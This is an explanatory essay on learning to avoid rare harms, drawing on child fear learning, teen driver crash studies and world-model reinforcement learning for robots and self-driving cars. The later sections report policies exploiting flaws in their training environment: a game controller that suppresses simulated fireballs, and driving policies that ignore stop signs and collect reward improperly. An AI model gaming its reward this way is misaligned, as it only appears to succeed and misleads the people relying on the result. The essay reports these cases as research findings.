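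A person can infer from many small, survivable bumps that a large crash would be terrible, without knowing any numbers. She only needs to have noticed that faster impacts do more damage, which she could learn from dropped cups and from how much more it hurts to run into something than to walk into it. Kretch and Adolph considered it an open question how and when children come to understand that longer falls end in harder landings. The inference also depends on the pattern continuing, which is very likely for collisions but may not be for other dangers.

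### Learning from other people

People have to learn about some dangers, such as electrified railway lines, from others because there is no mild version to practise on. According to *Watch and Learn* (Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner, 2021), most early learning about threats comes from other people rather than from direct harm.

Psychologists often study how people learn about danger with mild electric shocks. They measure the *skin conductance response*, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity when a person sweats slightly. Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015), in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, describe a comparison by Olsson and Phelps of three ways of learning that an angry face meant a shock was coming. Some people received the shocks, others watched a frightened-looking person receive them, and the rest were told that the face signaled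 a shock. All three groups showed similar skin responses to the face.

Cameron and colleagues then asked whether people could also learn from others how to prevent a shock. All 54 participants first learned from experience that a circle of one size led to a shock and one of another size didn't. Half then received instructions that a mouse click would cancel the shock, and the rest watched a four-minute film of a man doing it. Both groups later avoided the dangerous circle, and circles of similar size, to a comparable degree. But every participant had already felt the shock, so they learned from others only how to prevent it. The experiment doesn't show whether they could also have learned from a description how unpleasant it would be.

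People can also treat things as dangerous when no one has linked them with harm. In an experiment that Krypotos and colleagues describe, people first learned to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups. One symbol then came with shocks, which they could avoid by pressing a button. They also pressed the button for other symbols in its group, although those had never come with a shock and did not obviously resemble the first. Similarly, the word "poisonous" can make someone avoid a berry they have never seen.

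Children can learn about danger by watching others from an early age. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues report that 12-month-old babies can learn to avoid something from their mother's frightened face. In another study, children aged 8 to 12, teenagers and adults watched a 14-year-old learn which signal meant danger, and all three age groups showed similar skin responses. Children sometimes react physically to the danger signal even when they can't say which signal it was. But researchers who show young children only pictures of frightened faces often need to add a spoken warning to produce a lasting fear.

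Warnings work less well when a child has too little experience to use them. In one version of the visual cliff experiment, mothers stood on the far side of an apparent 30 cm drop covered with glass. When the mothers looked happy, 74% of babies crossed, and when they looked afraid, none went all the way across. But Karasik and colleagues point out that 11 of the 17 babies who saw a fearful face went over the edge before turning back, and would have fallen without the glass.

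Karasik and colleagues tested 30 babies on real drops while their mothers encouraged or discouraged them. Experienced crawlers and walkers followed their mothers' advice mainly when they couldn't tell whether a drop was safe. New walkers followed it inconsistently, and only at the most extreme drops. In earlier work on slopes, new walkers stepped onto an impossibly steep one in 75% of attempts when their mothers encouraged them, and did so more than half the time when their mothers told them not to. At this age, a warning evidently can't replace months of practice, but it can add to it. When researchers put slippery shoes on experienced 18-month-olds, the children started to follow their mothers' advice even on gentle slopes.

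A demonstrator's fear may also affect how bad a danger seems to the observer. Albert, Benke and Melzig (2026), in *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, showed 74 adults one of three films. In two of them, a man became short of breath after a particular shape appeared on a screen, and he looked either calm or frightened. The third showed an empty chair. Viewers learned which shape predicted breathlessness equally well whether the man looked calm or frightened. All three groups then experienced the breathlessness themselves. During this stage, only people who had watched the frightened man startled more strongly at a sudden noise when they saw the warning shape. This suggests that they had learned something from his fear beyond the prediction itself, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and regard the result as preliminary.

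Seeing others stay calm around a danger can even prevent people from learning to fear it later. Albert and colleagues describe an experiment by Mineka and Cook in which rhesus monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around a snake. When they later saw a monkey react to the snake with fear, they learned less fear or none. Monkeys that had first watched a frightened companion learned more readily. This effect is useful if the snake is harmless, but a child who has often seen adults drive too fast without worrying may be slower to take a warning about speeding seriously.

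Knowledge from others can also make people miss something good. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found rewards hidden in the empty space and scored almost four times as much.

A false belief that something is dangerous is especially hard to correct, because anyone who avoids the thing never finds out that it is safe. In an experiment by Solomon and colleagues, dogs learned to jump over a barrier when a buzzer warned of a shock. They kept jumping long after the experimenters had stopped the shocks. Similarly, a driver who has heard that a safe road is dangerous could avoid it for life.

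## How much do people still learn from bad outcomes?

New drivers are a good test of Karpathy's example. By the time they first drive alone, most people have learned from bumps, warnings and other people's accidents that hitting a wall is bad. Their risk of crashing is still higher in the first month than at any later time, so this knowledge alone does not make them as safe as they become with years of driving.

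### Crash rates with and without a parent in the car

Researchers measure teenagers' crash risk by fitting their cars with cameras and motion sensors. These also record near-crashes, in which a driver needs a last-moment manoeuvre to avoid a collision. *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*, a release from the US child-health institute NICHD, describes a study that followed 90 teenagers in Virginia from the learner period through their first year of driving alone. With a parent beside them, the teenagers had crashes and near-crashes about as often as adults. In their first three months of driving alone, their rate was eight times as high as in the three months before.

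The teenagers lost their parents' help with driving when they got their licences, but their own driving can't have become eight times worse that day. Simons-Morton and Ehsani explain in *Learning to Drive Safely* (2016) that supervising parents "co-drive" by telling the learner to slow down before a turn, or warning that a pedestrian might step out from a hidden crossing. The low crash rate during supervised driving therefore owes a lot to the parent's foresight, and the teenager gets little practice at noticing hazards without help.

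Once teenagers drive alone, experience seems to help. According to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, new drivers' crash rates fall fastest over the first six months and 1,000 miles, then more slowly for years. In *HazAPP*, O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues (2026) report a 40% drop after 18 months.

Drivers vary widely around these averages. *Variability in Crash and Near-Crash Risk among Novice Teenage Drivers* (Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues, 2014) followed 42 new drivers and sorted them into three groups by their overall rate of crashes and near-crashes. The table gives the rates per 10,000 km.

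| Months of driving alone | All 42 drivers | 13 low-risk drivers | 16 moderate-risk drivers | 13 high-risk drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 4–6 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 14.4 |
| 7–9 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| 10–12 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 15.9 |
| 13–15 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 11.5 |
| 16–18 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 15.5 |

Only the moderate-risk group improved by a statistically significant amount. The low-risk drivers had few crashes or near-crashes even in their first three months, so they can't have learned their caution from having many. The high-risk drivers had many and hardly improved. Without two extreme cases, their rate started at 11.5 and ended at 13.9. The groups are small, and the moderate-risk drivers' rate rose again after the first year, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But differences like these could explain why the Virginia study found no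 fall in crashes and near-crashes over the first year, since the average depends on how many drivers of each kind a study recruits.

Actual crashes were much rarer. Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk During the First Year*, counted them for the 82 Virginia teenagers who completed the study. The teenagers had nine crashes during the learner period. In their first year of driving alone, they drove about 380,000 miles in total. That year, 28 of them had 49 crashes that damaged property or were serious enough to report to the police, and the other 54 had none. The whole group had fewer crashes than Karpathy's "few hundred".

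### Knowing that crashes are bad and seeing one coming

*Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* reports that earlier studies attributed most of new drivers' early crashes to poor skills, inexperience and distraction rather than deliberate risk-taking. The Virginia teenagers took more care when the danger was obvious. They accelerated, braked and turned hard less often at night than by day, and less often on wet roads than on dry ones.

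People have more trouble with dangers that aren't obvious. O'Neal and colleagues report that over 45% of novice drivers' crashes come from a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard. *Personality Traits and Beliefs About Peers' On-Road Behaviors* describes three experiments in which experienced drivers were better than novices at predicting hazards in video clips. A driver may understand braking, but if she doesn't realise that a parked van could be hiding a child, she has no reason to work out whether she could stop in time.

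In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) asked 13 new drivers in England how they had improved. None had crashed. Some described learning from near misses. They said they had pulled out at a junction, thought afterwards that it had been too close, and judged the next gaps better. Some also came to feel that they could sense what another driver was about to do, without knowing how. The interviews can't confirm that the drivers' judgement improved, but they suggest how someone could learn from mistakes without crashing.

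All 13 also drove faster and followed other cars more closely as the months passed. The drivers attributed this to better skills, which may be partly right. But Simons-Morton and Ehsani note that drivers often make mistakes without a crash or other incident to alert them, and that repetition alone may produce complacency.

### Can practice replace crashes?

Learner drivers may learn partly from mistakes they make under supervision. Ehsani and colleagues found that teenagers who made more errors of vehicle control in their first ten hours of practice crashed less when they later drove alone. An increase of about 6.5 errors in the recorded samples was associated with a 56% lower crash risk at any given point. The researchers suggest that these errors were chances to learn, but parents who let their children attempt difficult manoeuvres may also have differed in other ways.

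The amount of practice may matter too. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) split the same Virginia teenagers into two halves, which averaged 53 and 17 hours of supervised driving. According to Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025), those who practised more had 30% fewer crashes and near-crashes. But nobody assigned the teenagers to practise more or less, and the difference was much clearer for girls than for boys. The analysis also didn't account for unexplained differences between drivers, and this omission can make a result look more certain than it is. Those differences were large in this group, as 11 teenagers had 32 of the 49 crashes.

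Training can improve hazard detection, but Simons-Morton and Ehsani found in their 2016 review that nobody had established that it reduces crashes. In a trial with more than 5,000 newly licensed Californians, Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) tested a short computer course that teaches drivers where hidden hazards might be. Their *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training Program for Novice Teen Drivers* reports no overall effect on crashes in the following year. Young men who took the course had about 24% fewer crashes than young men who didn't, but young women showed no significant benefit. Because the benefit appeared in only one subgroup, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

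O'Neal and colleagues are trying to improve what parents teach teenage drivers. They note that parents' comments usually concern steering and directions, and tend to come after a mistake. They randomly assigned some parents to take an online course on how to talk about hazards early, and 102 parent-teenager pairs completed the study. The trial measures what parents say and how teenagers drive, partly in a simulator where no hazard turns into a crash, so it can't show whether the course would reduce real crashes.

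Another randomised trial, *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* (2026), measured risky driving events, such as speeding. Teenagers who received feedback from a device in the car had 106.3 events per 1,000 miles, compared with 101.3 for those who received none. Teenagers who received feedback and whose parents had training in how to talk to them about driving had 77.7. Feedback on its own apparently did little, and talking about it with a parent may have helped teenagers see what to change.

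### Rare losses that people learn about by sampling

Uneventful drives can mislead a driver about the odds of a crash even if she notices every hazard. Psychologists have studied this problem with simple gambles. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave some people a written description of the odds. Others had to discover the odds by pressing two buttons, as often as they liked, to see sample outcomes at no cost. They then made one choice that counted.

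One of the problems offered these options:

- a certain loss of 3
- a 10% chance of losing 32 and a 90% chance of losing nothing

The gamble is slightly worse on average, because a 10% chance of losing 32 amounts to an average loss of 3.2. Of the people who read the odds, 36% chose it, while 72% of those who learned them by sampling did. This difference is called the *description-experience gap*. Compared with people who read the odds, people who learn them from experience tend to choose as if rare events mattered less.

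Much of the gap comes from small samples. People typically sampled about 15 times in all, or about seven times per button. The chance of never seeing the large loss in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and someone who never sees it will think the gamble is free. Suppose that all of these people gamble, and that the rest gamble as often as those who read the odds. The total is then

0.48 + 0.52 × 0.36 ≈ 0.67

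or 67%, close to the 72% who did. With only 25 people in each group, the difference amounts to about one person.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. But some of it remained even when people had seen outcomes in almost exactly the right proportions, so they must also have used the information differently. The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of problem and was clearest when one option was safe and the other risky.

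A driver who speeds and has never crashed is much like someone in an experiment who has pressed a button seven times and lost nothing. She may know the accident statistics, but in her own experience speeding has had no bad consequences. The laboratory problems give people either the statistics or the experience, so they can't show which has more influence on someone who has both.

### Buying insurance after the flood

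Flood insurance provides a test outside the laboratory. Americans can look up their flood risk on government maps, and most people know that a flood can ruin a house. If they relied only on this information, a recent flood would have little effect on how many people bought flood insurance.

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) compared flood and insurance records across the United States. In the year after a flood, the number of flood insurance policies in affected communities rose by about 9%. It then fell steadily and returned to its earlier level within about a decade.

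Some of the buyers may have had no choice, because the government requires certain people who receive disaster aid to insure their homes. But Gallagher also found that insurance purchases rose about a third as much in communities that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with ones that had. These residents had probably seen the flood on the news, so people can react to a bad outcome that happened to someone else, though it still seems to need to be recent.

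Gallagher found that the pattern best fits a model in which people update their estimate of the risk after each flood but forget older floods or never knew about them. A resident who knows of two floods in the past 100 years might estimate the risk at 2% a year, and another flood would raise that estimate only to about 3%. A neighbour who remembers only the last ten years would go from 0% to 10%, and back to 0% once the flood is more than ten years old. Lipton and colleagues' game-playing network similarly forgot its old falls.

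### Do people use reinforcement learning at all?

People learn from experience, but not necessarily the way a policy-gradient method does. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said that humans "don't really use RL, roughly speaking" (RL is reinforcement learning), except for simple, motor-like tasks such as throwing. He argued that people don't make hundreds of attempts at a problem and that they review afterwards which parts went well, whereas outcome rewards in language-model training reinforce every step of a successful answer. He also thought that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. A newborn zebra, for example, runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error.

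Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had taken nearly the opposite view a month earlier in Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said the basic learning processes in animals are prediction and trial-and-error control, and that imitation isn't one of them. Infants, he said, wave their hands and move their eyes to see what happens, with no example to copy. Patel objected that nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of" trial-and-error and prediction learning.

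Sutton and Karpathy disagree less than they seem to. For Sutton, learning from experience includes learning which events follow which, and this builds a model of the world without needing any reward. A driver who notices that cars often drift towards the line before changing lanes has learned from experience in this sense, though nothing good or bad has happened to her. Karpathy could accept all of this and still deny that people need hundreds of scored attempts. Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

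They do disagree about how much people learn from one another. Sutton's view is hard to reconcile with the 12-month-olds who avoided something after seeing their mother's frightened face. The babies were neither copying a movement nor learning from their own trial and error.

Neither man offered experiments to support his view, but neuroscientists have relevant evidence. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. These neurons fired strongly when a monkey received juice it didn't expect. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Their firing seemed to track the difference between the reward a monkey got and the reward it expected, which is the quantity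 that temporal-difference learning uses.

Drug experiments show that dopamine also affects what people learn. Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Dopamine-Dependent Prediction Errors Underpin Reward-Seeking Behaviour in Humans*, had volunteers choose between symbols to win money or avoid losing it. Those who took a drug that increases dopamine were better at learning to pick the winning symbols than those who took one that blocks it. The drugs made no clear difference to how well people learned to avoid losses, so the study is weaker evidence about how people learn to avoid bad outcomes than about how they learn to seek rewards.

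This evidence rules out a literal reading of Karpathy's remark, since human brains do use something like reinforcement learning for at least some choices. It doesn't show how much of everyday problem-solving works that way. A reward-prediction signal also doesn't prove that learning is model-free, because the signals Daw and colleagues measured in people also reflected planning. Researchers can use outcome devaluation to find out whether an action is a habit, but they have to test each action separately. Driving records show how few crashes most people have before they become competent, but not which learning process made them competent.

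Driving, too, is only partly covered by Karpathy's exception for motor skills. Steering, braking and keeping in lane are motor skills, and Simons-Morton and Ehsani cite evidence that most novices learn them reasonably well in about six hours. Learning to judge other drivers' intentions and to keep watching the road takes far longer. In test-track studies they describe, teenagers who had driven alone for a year, covering 3,000 miles on average, were no better than before at noticing a red light while using a phone.

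## Can a machine learn from crashes that happen only in a model?

A driver can foresee hitting a wall without actually hitting it. A policy-gradient learner can do something similar if it trains on predicted outcomes. It still needs a penalty before it learns to avoid an action, but the learning rule works the same way whether the crash is real or predicted by a computer.

### The loop, step by step

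For the car and the wall, learning from imagined crashes works like this:

1. **Collect experience.** The car makes some real drives and records what its camera sees, what it does and what happens next. A person can do the driving.
2. **Train a world model.** A network learns from the recordings to predict the next situation from the current one and the action.
3. **Generate imagined episodes.** The model starts from a recorded situation. The policy picks an action, the model predicts what follows, and the policy picks its next action from that prediction.
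4. **Score the episodes.** A written rule or another trained network gives each imagined drive a reward, such as −1 if it ends in the wall.
5. **Update the policy.** The policy-gradient rule treats the imagined scores as if they were real.

The improved policy can then make more real drives, which add to the recordings.

Much of the saving comes from the second step. A drive with 500 recorded moments may give a policy-gradient learner only one score, but it gives the world model 500 examples of how the car responds to its controls. Imagined drives require only computing time. The one-parameter car from earlier needed about 79 crashes and 10,100 episodes to reduce its risk to 0.1%, and with an accurate model all of them could be imaginary.

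But if nothing in its data shows a solid object stopping a car, the model may predict that the car drives straight through the wall.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

Richard Sutton built this loop into a program called Dyna around 1990. After each real step, Dyna learned from the result, recorded it in a table, and then practised on imagined steps drawn from the table. In a maze exercise in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, a learner with no imagined steps took about 25 episodes to find a nearly optimal route, while one with 50 imagined steps for every real one took about three.

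A table can describe a small maze but not a stream of camera pictures, so Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used neural networks in *World Models*. One network compressed each frame of a game into a short list of numbers, and another predicted the range of lists that might follow a given action. A very small third network, the controller, chose the actions.

They tested this on a game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by staying alive. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained the model on them, and then trained the controller entirely inside the model. For the controller, they used an evolutionary method, which keeps the variants that score best, rather than a policy gradient. In the real game, their best controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that counts as solving the task.

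The controller could train without dying in the real game because the model it trained in was built from recordings of a random player that had already died there many times. A random player lasts only about 210 of a possible 2,100 steps, so nearly all the recorded games must have ended in death.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the idea further in a series of systems called Dreamer, which train a policy and a value function on imagined sequences. In 2022, a version called DayDreamer taught a real four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. The robot kept collecting data as it learned, so it still stumbled in the real world. Dreamer 4, from 2025, collected no data of its own while learning. Its model learned from recordings of people playing *Minecraft*, and its policy practised only inside that model. It then collected diamonds in the real game, which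 takes more than 20,000 actions, although it succeeded in only a small share of attempts.

### Practising in advance or planning on the spot

One way to use a world model is to train a policy on imagined episodes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this from planning, in which the system consults the model when it has to choose, as EMPA does. A car trained on imagined episodes can brake at once, without running a simulation first.

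Planning takes computation at every decision, but a planner benefits as soon as someone corrects the model. A trained policy is quicker, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can retain the model's biases even when it no longer uses the model. If the model wrongly showed cars stopping easily on ice, the policy would need retraining after engineers fixed the mistake.

The model can also be a *simulator* that people wrote by hand. Its designers specify how cars accelerate, where the road ends and what counts as a collision, so it can simulate a car hitting a wall accurately without any crash data. But the designers have to know these rules and be able to write them down, which is hard for things like how a tissue crumples or when a pedestrian hesitates. A learned model can pick up such behaviour from recordings, but it may be badly wrong where recordings are scarce. Engineers can also combine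 the two by building simulators partly from learned components.

### Robots that practise in predicted video

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms to finish a task without touching an obstacle. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes a camera picture and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The world model is a video generator adapted to show the results of those movements. For each starting picture, the policy makes 16 attempts inside the world model. One network scores progress on the task, and another estimates the chance of hitting the obstacle at each step. An attempt's risk score is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, so a long stretch of safe movement doesn't lower the score of an attempt that includes a collision.

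The method is a version of GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. It calculates one advantage for the task reward and another for the safety cost, then combines them:

combined advantage = reward advantage − η × cost advantage

The weight η rises when the average cost is above a limit of 0.2 and falls when it is below.

Suppose there are four attempts. Two succeed and earn a reward of 1, and two fail and earn 0. One of the successful attempts hits the obstacle and gets a cost of 1, and the other three attempts get a cost of 0. The reward advantages are +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. The cost advantages are about +1.73 for the attempt that hit the obstacle and −0.58 for each of the other three.

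| Attempt | Combined advantage if η = 0.2 | Combined advantage if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a collision | +0.65 | −0.73 |
| Safe success | +1.12 | +1.58 |
| Safe failure (each of two) | −0.88 | −0.42 |

With η at 0.2, training makes the collision *more* likely because it came with a success. The average cost of 0.25 is above the limit, so η rises, but only by 0.0025 at *SafeDojo*'s settings. Training has at most 100 updates, so the starting value matters a great deal. On one test task, 38% of attempts succeeded without a collision when η started at 0.1, compared with 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

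The table below compares *SafeDojo* with its starting policy and two other methods, SafeVLA and WoVR. Of those two, only SafeVLA uses a safety cost and only WoVR uses a world model. "Safe success" means finishing the task without touching the obstacle.

| Method | Safe success, simulated training layouts | Safe success, new simulated layouts | Task success, real robot | Safe success, real robot |
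|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 39.0% | 43.4% | 20% | 10% |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 49.5% | 40% | 36% |
| WoVR | 37.6% | 44.0% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% | 76% | 70% |

The real-robot figures are rough because they come from only 50 trials per method, ten on each of five tasks. They still suggest that imagined practice alone doesn't teach a robot to avoid collisions, since WoVR finished most of the real tasks but usually hit the obstacle along the way. On new simulated layouts, where the obstacle had moved, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA almost disappeared.

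The real robot supplied only 50 demonstrations per task, all free of collisions. The collisions came from a hand-built simulator. For each group of four tasks, the world model and the safety network trained on 1,500 recorded attempts, 750 of which included a collision. Those recordings were enough for the policy to practise without collecting any more collisions.

### Can a model imagine failures it has never seen?

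In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted a video model called Prophet to one robot dataset, BRIDGE, using only successful demonstrations. When they gave it other arm movements, it produced believable videos of failures, such as a gripper stopping short of its target or drifting away after touching it.

A model can predict a failed grasp it has never seen because the failure is a new combination of familiar events. Successful recordings show that an object stays put until the gripper closes on it. From this, the model can predict that if a movement ends beside a cup, the cup will stay where it is.

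However, the evidence consists of pictured examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often such predicted failures matched real ones. Prophet had also trained on more than 31 million sampled sequences from other robot datasets before it received any BRIDGE data, and some of those may have contained failures. A missed cup is also simpler to predict than a glass shattering on the floor, which would require some information about glass.

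Practice inside Prophet improved performance on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies for 100 updates on each of four tasks, starting from 20 photographs per task. A vision-language model classified each attempt as a success or failure based on the predicted video. Average success on the real robot rose by 25 to 30 percentage points, and the best policy went from 52% to 82%.

In one task, that policy learned to grasp a bowl from the right, although every human demonstration had approached from the left. The original policy already tried the right side, but very rarely. When one of these attempts worked in the model, training made the approach more likely. The policy still had to try an action before it could learn from it, but its many failed attempts could happen in video.

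### What "no unsafe steps" leaves out

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* compared the model-free learner that took roughly 50,000 steps on grass with a method called DROPJ. DROPJ took no unsafe steps during training because it practised only in a learned simulator.

The comparison leaves out the driving used to train the simulator. The researchers played the racing game themselves for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each. They mostly drove safely but sometimes drove unsafely on purpose to give the simulator examples. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* doesn't report how many of those 600,000 steps were on grass. That number may well be far below 50,000, but it isn't zero. The "real world" in this experiment is also a video game, so neither method put a physical car at risk.

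In DROPJ, a person drives in the learned simulator for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, and then compares 500 pairs of short clips. For each pair, the person says whether either clip is unsafe and, if both are safe, which is better. A network learns to score driving from these answers. The car then plans as it drives by simulating many sequences of actions and starting on the one with the highest predicted score, so DROPJ doesn't train a driving policy either.

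The resulting car almost never touched the grass, but it covered less of the track, scoring about 2,100 points compared with the model-free learner's 2,800. The method still worked when 60% of the human answers about two safe clips were wrong, but it failed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

The researchers suggest ways to gather the necessary data with physical machines. A vehicle could stop gently against foam barriers, and a robot could drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. A driver could record places close to a cliff edge and label them unsafe. These are mild versions of the accident, like toddlers' small falls, and someone or something has to generalize from them to the serious one.

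### Driving in simulated traffic

Hand-built simulators can provide huge numbers of crashes. In 2025, Apple researchers used one to train a driving policy called GIGAFLOW over about 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The policy learned by *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic therefore becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing new lessons.

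An open version followed in December 2026. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that they trained a driving policy on a trillion simulated steps. Their software can run 10.5 million steps per second on eight graphics processors, so a trillion steps would take about 26 hours at that rate. The policy has only 3.8 million parameters. In simulated towns, it collides or leaves the road about once every 680,000 km.

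That figure comes from the same maps and kind of traffic the policy trained on. Charraut and colleagues say it doesn't measure how well the policy handles new places or drivers. On nuPlan, a standard test it hadn't trained on, the policy scored 91.8 when the surrounding cars reacted to it and 87.5 when they replayed recorded movements. A hand-written planner scored 92.1 and 92.8, respectively. The policy may have done worse among replayed cars because it trained among copies of itself and learned to drive as if other cars would make room.

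*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, turned recordings of real traffic into interactive worlds and ran up to 196,608 of them at once. Its teacher policy began with random parameters and learned by PPO, a policy-gradient method, without copying human drivers. An event such as a collision brought a penalty and ended the episode, so the policy received no further reward for that drive. A second network then learned to imitate the teacher from camera images alone, so it didn't have to go through the crashes itself.

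The teacher in *DriveZero* also plans as it drives. It samples several possible first actions, simulates a few steps of each, and adds its value function's estimate of what would follow. This raised its average nuPlan score slightly, from 93.01 to 93.57.

At this scale, even the slow policy-gradient rule from earlier becomes practical. By the same formula, the one-parameter car would need about 10 million episodes and 148 crashes to bring its risk down to one in a million. Running 196,608 episodes at a time, it would need only about 51 rounds. The rule still needs as many crashes as before, but in simulation they do almost no harm.

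Getting into trouble in simulation can also teach a policy skills that good human driving rarely shows, such as recovering from the edge of the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates this with two policies that start near the edge. The one trained through self-play slows down and steers back, while the one trained to imitate experts drifts off the road.

The variety of streets matters as well as the number of drives, because a million drives on the same street teach little about other streets. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varied the number of maps used for self-play. With 10 maps, the policy caused a collision in 42.8% of test drives among cars that followed a standard traffic rule. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps, and only a little further, to 3.8%, with 50,000.

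### Errors that build up

A world model usually predicts a long episode by feeding its own predictions back in, so a small mistake can affect everything that follows. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of a serious error, an imagined episode of 50 steps has a 61% chance of containing none, and one of 200 steps has a 13% chance.

Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that has passed out of view. If the robot's model stops tracking the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses that path. By the time the obstacle reappears, the robot may be unable to stop. Researchers often keep imagined episodes short for this reason. *SafeDojo* also freezes some video frames during the model's training so that the model handles imperfect input better.

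A model can produce realistic video and still predict the wrong outcome. When Zhang and colleagues asked several models to show a robot closing a drawer, one produced sharp, realistic video in which the drawer never fully closed. It scored almost the same as Prophet on standard measures of picture quality. The researchers therefore compared how things moved in the predicted and real videos. Model versions that predicted motion more accurately also improved the policy more, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.94 for two measures of accuracy.

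### Policies that exploit the model

Even a model that is right on average can mislead a learner that searches for high scores. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0 points, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average, but a learner that picks that action will get 0 points. With 1,000 actions, the highest estimate rises to about 3.2, so searching through more actions makes the overestimate larger.

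In Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game, the controller learned to exploit flaws in the model. When the model's predictions had almost no randomness, the controller survived 2,086 of 2,100 steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a random player. It had discovered movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing and made fireballs disappear as they formed. These tricks became unreliable when the researchers made the model more random. The controller then survived only 918 steps in the model but 1,092 in the real game.

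Zhang and colleagues report a behavior in Prophet that a policy might exploit in a similar way. The people who recorded their demonstrations sometimes moved an object by hand while the robot was working, and Prophet sometimes predicted such adjustments too. The researchers take this as a sign of how faithfully Prophet learned from the recordings. But a policy could come to depend on an object shifting into place, which won't happen when nobody is there to move it.

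Policies exploit hand-built simulators as well. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they are eventually meant to drive. The policies mostly chose the correct lane for a turn and got through the test intersections without collisions. But they also ignored stop signs, found ways to collect reward improperly at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

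*DriveZero* guards against small errors by keeping its usual action unless an alternative scores better by a set margin. This helps when the score differences are mostly noise, but not when the model is badly and confidently wrong.

### Dangers missing from the data

Suppose a planning car faces the driver's earlier choice at a bend with a 10% chance of ice. It can take the bend at 12 m/s and crash if there is ice, or at 8 m/s, which is always safe. It loses 100 points for a crash and 1 point for the delay of driving at 8 m/s. But nearly all the car's recordings come from warm weather, and the chance of ice in its model is 0.1%.

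| Speed | Expected loss according to the model | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
| 8 m/s | 1 | 1 |

The car chooses 12 m/s, because 0.1 is less than 1. Its reasoning is correct, but it will crash on about one in ten such bends. Imagining more drives wouldn't help, because in a million imagined drives at 12 m/s it would crash about 1,000 times, and the average loss would still be about 0.1 points. A policy trained in the model would learn the same mistake.

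The model's estimate of the chance of ice doesn't have to be exact. The two speeds are equally good when the chance is 1%, so any estimate above that would make the car slow down. Researchers can therefore train several models on the same data and make the planner cautious where their estimates differ. If five models put the chance of ice at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 5% and 8%, the average is about 2.7%, which is enough to make the car choose 8 m/s. But if the data came only from warm roads, all five may estimate 0.1%, and their agreement would not be evidence that ice is unlikely.

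A model can also leave out a danger that appears in its data. Some world models, such as the one in DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, predict only what matters for reward and for choosing actions. Wang and colleagues warn that two situations can be identical in these respects but differ in safety. If a delivery robot's reward depends only on arrival time, its model is unlikely to distinguish a wet floor from a dry one before someone slips.

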